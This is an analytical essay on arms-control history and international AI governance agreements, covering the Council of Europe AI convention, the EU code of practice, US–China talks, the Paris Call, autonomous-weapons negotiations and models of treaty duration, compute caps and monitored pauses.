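In *Arms Control Among Rivals* (2021), Maurer draws on this history to argue that the United States should avoid limits where it has a decisive advantage, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals lead in weapons it does not want. This advice is sensible as long as the advantage lasts, and Maurer accepts that limits may become more attractive as rivals catch up. But waiting can make agreement harder. By the time Kissinger wanted to limit MIRVs, the Americans had finished testing them and the Soviets had no reason to stop before they had done the same. If two governments both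 followed the advice, their treaty would also leave out whatever either of them did best, unless they traded one advantage for another, as governments did in 1922.

### Biological weapons, 1972

Governments had tried for years to ban chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, because armies valued them less. Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 because he had concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but lets them keep small amounts of dangerous agents for peaceful or protective purposes, such as testing vaccines.

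Negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention gave up inspections but kept the ban on the weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also does not prohibit research, which can look much the same whether its purpose is defence or attack.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

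Even this did not lead to inspections. The United States opposed them in 1991, mainly to protect its own defensive research, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have required members to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose military and commercial secrets. The talks then collapsed.

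The Biological Weapons Convention left no comparable weapon legal, but governments could still make the banned weapons in secret, which was a nearly perfect substitute for making them openly. The secret Soviet programme would probably have been large without the treaty too, so it is hard to blame the treaty for it. But other governments had less reason to look for such a programme once the Soviet Union had promised not to have one.

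The convention's benefits come mostly from its effect on other countries. Governments that had little interest in these weapons could renounce them without worrying much about whether their neighbours did, and none now openly claims a right to have them. A state that cheats has to hide its work, which makes it harder to train troops or threaten an enemy. The ban also gave American and British officials a legal basis for confronting Moscow once defectors had revealed the programme. It deserves less credit for American restraint, because Nixon renounced biological weapons three years before the convention opened for signature.

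### How close the substitute is

A narrow limit reduces a state's military power least when the activity left free is a close substitute for the limited one. Suppose a treaty stops a state from buying 100 units of military power in one form, and the state spends all the money on something the treaty leaves free. If the money buys 90% as much power there, the treaty has removed only 10 units. If it buys 20% as much, the treaty has removed 80.

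How closely an unrestricted activity can substitute for a restricted one depends on what the treaty is for. Underground tests could replace atmospheric tests for weapons designers, but they spread much less fallout. The 1963 treaty was therefore easy to sign, because the generals lost little, and still worth having, because the public benefited a lot. Extra warheads on the same missile, however, gave the generals what more launchers would have given them and were just as dangerous to everyone else.

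## What AI agreements have left out so far

International agreements on AI have so far limited very little, whereas the arms-control treaties put real limits on some weapons and left others unrestricted. As of December 2026, governments had agreed on a human-rights treaty, a European code for developers, a US–China dialogue, a declaration in Paris and a plan to write rules for autonomous weapons, but they had not agreed to cap the size of a training run or to let one another inspect data centres.

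### A treaty with a choice inside it

In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty opened for signature that September. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped to negotiate it, but China did not take part.

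The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission and campaign groups wanted the same rules for companies as for public bodies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to extend it to companies. Under the compromise in Article 3, a party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies working for them. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, either by applying the treaty's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can amend at any time.

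Two states can therefore ratify the same treaty and take on different obligations. Article 3 works somewhat like the separate terms in Gilligan's model, except that each state largely writes its own terms and does not need the other members to accept them. Parties also agree to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough may not have to pass new ones.

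Article 3 also contains three exemptions. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether. So does research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions cover the activities in which governments compete hardest. A company could train a far more capable model, or an army could build one, largely outside the treaty.

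In March 2024, as negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention were ending, the EU's data protection supervisor warned that the draft was so general and largely declaratory that countries would apply it differently. The final treaty has no inspectors and no penalties. Within two years of joining, each party must report to the others on what it has done, with further reports after that. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

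The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and six smaller European states signed the treaty on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty, which takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, it had not reached that number. The signers gained a common set of principles and gave up little. The EU could carry out the treaty through the AI Act, which it had already passed, and the United States kept its freedom to decide how to regulate its companies.

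### A code with a law behind it

Although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is not a typical international agreement, the EU was in effect negotiating with foreign companies, most of them American. The AI Act leaves open the details of what developers of the largest models must do about serious risks. Independent experts wrote the code to fill in those details, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented on three drafts. Companies must obey the Act but can choose whether to sign the code.

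The list of risks that every developer of a very large model must assess became shorter along the way. The first draft, in November 2024, named six:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination;
- the use of AI to automate AI research.

The final code names only the first four. Companies must still consider whether a model creates other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and its ability to automate AI research is one factor they take into account. But they have more room to decide that neither matters in a given case. In Lifland's estimates, limits on AI-assisted research slowed progress far more than delaying one training run, which suggests that demoting automated research was not a small change.

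The promise of outside testing also has exceptions. A company must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or it looked for evaluators and could not find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. Companies write their own definitions of acceptable risk, which the EU's AI Office can question, and publish summaries of their safety plans only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

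Even so, the code requires much more than the other texts do. A signer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. The Commission can demand information and test models itself. From August 2026, it can also fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

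Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either. Weeks before Mistral signed, its chief executive had joined more than 40 other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

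The consequences of not signing explain much of this. A developer that refused to sign would still have to comply with the Act and convince the AI Office that its own methods were adequate, while a signer could point to the code. The Commission also said that in the first year it would treat signers as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The EU gave up some strictness and got most of the leading Western developers to accept a single method of compliance.

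### Washington and Beijing

No such law binds the United States and China. The two countries held an official meeting on AI in May 2024, then no more for over two years, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in September. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the September talks as the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

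At those talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House announced the result after Xi's state visit later that month. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and have a channel for communicating about incidents.

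The announcement did not define an incident, so the term might or might not cover a stolen model, a power cut caused by a faulty AI system, or a cyberattack by a criminal using an American model. Berkowitz adds that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with equally little detail, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

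Neither government at the Xi-Trump summit accepted any limit on what it could build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the summit left unresolved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His remark makes it fairly clear that the administration wanted to talk to Beijing but did not want the talks to produce rules.

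The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". He later repeated the narrower version.

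If the understanding covers every military decision, it would affect drones that choose their own targets and defences that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react. If it covers only major operations, both armed forces could use such weapons freely once a commander had ordered the operation. The word "involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person approves each strike, watches a screen with the power to stop the system, or signs one order at the start of a campaign.

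China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as something Xi called for, not as an agreement between the two men. Beijing may have accepted what Bessent described and chosen not to publicise it, or it may have accepted only a general principle. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

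An earlier promise, from November 2024, was narrower but clearer. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so publicly. The 2026 understanding may cover many more weapons, but nobody outside the two governments can tell which ones.

The United States probably gave up little in the understanding. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the leaders met, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese customers could rent. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disagreements over chips and export controls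 remained. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The Paris Call

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, President Macron of France brought together around 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. The resulting declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), cites an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" on transparency, incident reporting and verification, but sets no deadline for any of them.

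The declaration's promise to support outside testing applies only "where appropriate" and where consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already lets outsiders test some of its models can keep the promise without changing anything. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk, so two companies could get the same alarming result from the same test and make opposite decisions about release.

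Other parts are vague about whether anything will be built. The signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would be useful if carried out. On incidents, they only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise is that developers will be able to shut down models under their control, including models in training or in use inside the company. The text does not specify when they must do so or who could order them to.

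The declaration clearly reflects some of its signers' interests. Companies wanted predictable rules. Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give companies legal certainty, but did not promise to pass any. Several signers, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, publish or host open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The declaration acknowledges the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, but it also calls for preserving the benefits of open-weight development and does not restrict the release of such models.

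Accounts of the membership differ slightly. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies. Government.nl lists nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, excluding Japan's Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States or China, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign.

Google stayed out of the Paris Call even though it had signed the European code, which requires far more. Signing the code made it easier for Google to comply with a law that applied to it anyway, while staying out of the Paris Call had no legal consequences. Google may have had other reasons, but a company's willingness to sign evidently depends on more than how strict the text is.

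Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). It will have to persuade the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, involve many more countries and have gone on much longer. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties include the United States, Russia and China. The parties first put the subject on their agenda in 2013. More than 120 countries have said they want a binding treaty, and in 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude one by 2026.

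On 21 November 2026, the parties to U.N. talks on autonomous weapons agreed to start developing rules but did not commit to a treaty, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They gave experts two years to draw up a text and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

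Neither side gave up its main demand. Supporters of a treaty obtained a shorter timetable than the American one and kept the option of a binding text, while the United States and Russia did not have to accept one. Because the parties take decisions by consensus, either government could still block the result in two years, so both gave up little by joining the decision.

Even a binding text could be narrow. In a 2018 position paper, China defined the weapons it wanted to prohibit as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started and that could learn to go beyond what humans expected. Armies have little use for such weapons, so a ban based on this definition would not cover most of the autonomous weapons they are developing.

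### The five results compared

| Result | Members | Binding force | Scope | Verification | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signers include the EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan; not China | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Public bodies; each state chooses how to deal with companies | Reports by the parties and oversight at home | National security, defence and most research before use |
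| EU code of practice, 2025 | Most leading Western developers; xAI in part; not Meta | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | General-purpose models on the EU market, with safety duties for the largest | EU officials can demand information and test models | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| US–China results, 2026 | United States and China | No binding text published | Dialogue, messages about incidents, human involvement in military decisions | None announced | Unclear, because the main terms are undefined |
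| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies; not the US, China, Google or Meta | Non-binding | Testing, incident reports and shutdown of advanced models | No common system; outside testing "where appropriate" | None stated, but the main promises are qualified |
| Geneva decision, 2026 | Parties to the UN convention, including the US, Russia and China | Undecided | Autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided |

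Only the European code combines detailed duties with an authority that can punish companies that neglect them. This works because the EU controls access to a market that developers want. No authority has similar power over the United States or China, and those two governments have promised each other the least.

### Cheap promises and useful channels

The sceptical reading is that governments and companies signed these texts because the texts required almost nothing of them. Much of the wording supports this reading. States may "maintain" the laws they have, developers may follow "existing practices", and the American and Chinese armed forces have to keep humans "involved" in some unspecified way. The signers will probably keep most of these promises, but doing so will not show how they would behave under a demanding agreement.

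A weak text can also do some harm. Leaders can present it as progress and turn to other problems, and officials who spend two years negotiating it have less time for anything stricter. Whether this is a real loss depends on what else was possible. Macron could not have got the United States or China to sign a binding treaty by changing a few phrases, so the realistic alternative to the Paris Call was probably no text. The complaint is stronger for the Council of Europe convention. European governments might have agreed on stricter rules for companies among themselves, and they accepted the choice in Article 3 largely to keep countries such as the United States in the treaty.

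The case for an incident channel is different because the channel can be useful without restraining anyone. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want Washington and Beijing to have a standing arrangement before a crisis. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them worthwhile. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, goes further and proposes a channel designed to require little of either country. It would be voluntary, contain no enforceable commitments and give neither side an advantage. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise proposes that experts share information without trading concessions, and would postpone red lines until the two governments trust each other more.

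Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network by mistake. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it is an attack. If the White House can tell them within an hour what happened and how to block the agent, they are less likely to retaliate, and neither country has had to give up any AI capability.

The Cold War hotline is the obvious precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message from Khrushchev took around 12 hours to reach American leaders in readable form, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying towards a US ship that had been attacked, and were not joining the war. This explained flights that Soviet leaders might otherwise have misread, although the hotline did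 not limit any weapons.

The US–China record is less encouraging. The military maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as a model began in 1998, but China suspended them in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a direct telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when communication matters most.

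Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance of an AI incident that one government could mistake for an attack, and that one such mistake in five would lead to fighting. The annual risk of fighting is then 2%. If a prompt explanation halves the chance of fighting, a crisis channel between governments that always works cuts the risk to 1%, and one that the other side answers only half the time cuts it to 1.5%. Even the unreliable channel removes a quarter of the risk and costs very little to run. A channel that nobody answers in a crisis removes none of it, and may make things worse if officials take the silence as a sign of guilt.

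The receiving government must also believe what it hears. Under the logogram proposal, governments would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state and keep this one for accidents, thefts, criminal acts and loss of control. This division makes sense after an investigation, but in the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident it is, and a government that had launched an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident. Regular contact between technical officials when there is no incident should help, because they would learn what a normal report looks like and whom they can trust.

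Shared terms would help too, but the two governments have made less progress on them than the White House suggested. It said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", yet Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later. The name hardly matters, but the officials who answer the channel need a common definition of an incident and a list of the facts each side will report about one. Negotiators could settle both without asking either country to slow its AI development or open a data centre to inspectors.

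## Duration, exit and later strengthening

Governments often hope to strengthen a vague AI agreement after signing it, and will want to know how they can leave a strict one. A state that binds itself for twenty years gives up the freedom to respond if the technology, its rivals or its own voters change. It could keep that freedom by insisting on a two-year agreement, but it would have no assurance that its rivals will hold back after it expires.

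### How long states bind themselves

States usually leave themselves a way out of international agreements, although a common view in international relations is that they make their promises believable by limiting their own freedom to act. In a random sample of agreements analysed in Koremenos's *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), 70% let members withdraw and 19% had escape clauses, which let a member set aside its duties for a time without leaving. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the typical agreement in the sample has an end date, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

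One reason governments limit an agreement's term is that they often cannot tell in advance who will gain most. In the formal model of *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, they learn this from experience and then renegotiate, so greater uncertainty makes a limited term more attractive. A limited term is less useful when results vary a lot by chance, because the parties then learn little from experience. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, exporters who expected demand for their beans to grow did not want permanent quotas. A limited term satisfied them, and governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats an end date as a kind of insurance, which governments include more often when they are uncertain or averse to risk, and less often when it is burdensome.

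Short terms may also make negotiations shorter. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). This fits Fearon's argument that states hold out longer when the terms will bind them for longer. But subjects that need permanent treaties may also be the hardest to negotiate, so an end date would not necessarily have halved the negotiating time.

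An exit clause reassures a state that it can leave if others do or if circumstances change, while a long notice period stops members from leaving suddenly to exploit the rest. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out both arguments. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the country rejoined 107 days later.

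*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a deal that favours one side, although neither knows at first which. Each side stays while it is hopeful enough that it is the one favoured, so the deal can end too early or last too long. Vague terms prolong the deal because the parties take longer to find out who is losing. The US–China understanding on human involvement in military AI may likewise last because neither government can easily tell what the other has given up.

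### Two nuclear treaties that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. In the statement Finke quotes, he said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The treaty ended in June 2002.

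Each side was therefore formally assured of only six months at a time, yet the treaty lasted thirty years. The day after it ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. START II had never taken effect, so the United States lost the prospect of a limit rather than one already in force, but it was the limit that negotiators had failed to get in 1972.

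New START had a fixed term of ten years from February 2011 and allowed one five-year extension, which both governments agreed to in 2021. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for one more year after it expired. CSIS's *Should the United States Extend New START Limits?* includes a clip in which Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea. By January 2026 he was telling the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires" (quoted by the Quincy Institute), and promising a better agreement with more countries.

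New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026). As a commentary from Carleton University notes, no treaty constrained American and Russian nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump then said he would seek a format that included China, whose arsenal is growing quickly.

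A fixed term makes it easier for a reluctant government to let an agreement end. To end the missile-defence treaty, Bush had to announce a decision, justify it and wait for the withdrawal to take effect, whereas New START ended because the two governments did nothing. A fixed term does not guarantee compliance until the agreement expires, as Russia's suspension of New START shows.

### A cap that loosens by itself

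An AI agreement can also weaken even if every party complies with it. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, a fixed compute cap permits increasingly capable systems. The table shows how much this effect depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Effective cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
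|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 times the original | 4 times | 32 times |
| Threefold | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| Fivefold | 5 times | 25 times | 3,125 times |

If training efficiency triples each year, the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years allow models as capable as those that take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That is 24 times the level at which the EU's duties for the largest models begin. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow these efficiency gains. Without them, a cap might speed up the gains, because developers who could not use more compute would have more reason to find ways of using less.

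To keep the same models out of reach at this rate, members would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. A treaty could schedule those cuts in advance or let a technical body make them. If each cut needs every member's consent, any member that prefers the looser cap can block it.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

Chips also accumulate during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how this affects an agreement under which two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped alone, figures Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Catching up would take that long because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

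Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of its research every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more computing power to cheat with. The gap in ability has not changed, but the time needed to close it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond.

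The next question in the model is whether both countries would still pay for enough monitoring. A pause that both keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1. A successful cheat gets 3.2 and leaves the other country with 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1. Cheating is no better than keeping the pause once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach 32%, so monitoring costs more.

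| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the pause is worth less than the value of 1 that each country expects from a race, so they would not renew it. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, when a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned restart at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start the pause. The pause would end earlier, at month 10.9, if restarting development took two months or if computing power doubled every three months. If the agreement also committed the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would be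 safer and the pause could last until month 25.5.

Agreement is harder between similar rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the basic monitoring cost. Export controls that limit the follower's compute may therefore make a pause easier to police, even if a wider lead gives the follower less reason to want one, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

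Gan describes the dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, and concedes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates depend heavily on those values and on the assumed risks. The game gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80% in Gan's simulation of a race between the two countries. When the game uses the simulated risks, the leader would rather stay paused than race against a rival that cheats, so its threat to resume is not credible until after 6.1 months of safety research. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

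The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits through all 36 months is overtaken but still reaches the most advanced AI first, soon after it restarts. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The monitoring cost covers money and equipment but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, and the model leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. Gan thinks such omitted factors could make an agreement harder or easier.

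A 32% chance of discovery is also low. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times as much as either country in the example would pay for.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Growing stocks of chips make a pause harder to police, so negotiators have a reason to limit chips as well as training. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking. The MIRI draft partly limits the supply of chips by closing any chip factory that inspectors cannot monitor. The AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause would need a similar limit or much cheaper monitoring.

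### Deciding when to relax the limits

Members also need a way to tell when they can safely relax the limits. Finke looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment, and none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had done its job. Their exit rules mostly covered members who wanted to leave before then.

Finke considers a training cap agreed by the NATO countries and China, and grades seven approaches on four criteria. These are accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when members have met it), sovereignty (how much freedom governments keep), and precedent (how well similar terms have worked before).

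| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
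| Conditions to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and on that basis ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. By that ranking, preparedness is the best condition. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, but nobody has agreed how much is enough. One possible test is whether paid testers can make a model produce harmful output. In an open challenge that Finke cites, several testers defeated a system on all ten test cases within five days.

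Some of the other conditions would be easy to manipulate. Someone who wanted to keep the limits in force could cause an AI incident on purpose. If the agreement could end only once a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state could prolong the limits by staying out.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions. If members cannot accept its proposals by the end of that period, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). Finke includes the withdrawal clause because a state outside the agreement might catch up, and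 would leave it out if none could.

The grades are one researcher's judgements, but the comparison shows the appeal of a fixed expiry date. Everyone can tell when it has passed, and nobody has to agree on what "safe" means. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. An expiry date also favours the member most eager to resume, which can end the limits by refusing an extension. If the limits instead continued until every member agreed to relax them, the most cautious member could keep them in place, and fewer governments would sign.

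### Framework conventions

Finke's two stages resemble a framework convention, a treaty in which governments accept general duties and leave the details to later treaties called protocols. The usual example of success is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to study the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would set the limits first and leave the conditions for lifting them until later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

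Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, assess the strategy for AI. Vague duties are easier to accept, so a framework might bring together governments that would otherwise form rival groups, one around the United States and another around China. A framework also leaves governments room to learn. Treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed one that governments rush through could lock in bad rules for decades.

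The disadvantage of a framework convention is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after its parent convention on climate change, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be slow too. Some governments may do only the minimum and treat that as enough.

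Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but contain specific duties wherever states already agree, with a body to verify compliance from the start. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to the benefits of AI depend on compliance. They do not regard the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute, because it mostly repeats existing duties and other states can join only if every member consents.

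The deadlines are a useful idea, but the specific duties may be hard to agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in which governments agreed that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Governments can accept those words without agreeing on anything a developer must stop doing. If they cannot agree on specific duties, the hybrid will become an ordinary framework convention, with the same delays.

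### Test bans after 1963

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground was also supposed to be a first step, and its preamble committed members to seek an end to all tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976 they accepted the same limit for individual civilian explosions, such as those for digging canals. The 1974 and 1976 treaties didn't take effect until December 1990, after negotiators had added better ways to measure the explosions.

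Governments finally adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China, India, Pakistan and Egypt are among those that have not, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) attributed both the defeat and the drive for missile defence to a clash of world views in Washington. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

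The full ban has still done some good. Its monitoring stations operate, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. That restraint may not last. American officials accuse China of a secret test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis".

This history does not prove that the partial ban led to the full one. The full ban came 33 years later, only after the Cold War had ended, and that change in politics may have mattered more than the earlier treaties.

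### When rivals accept inspectors

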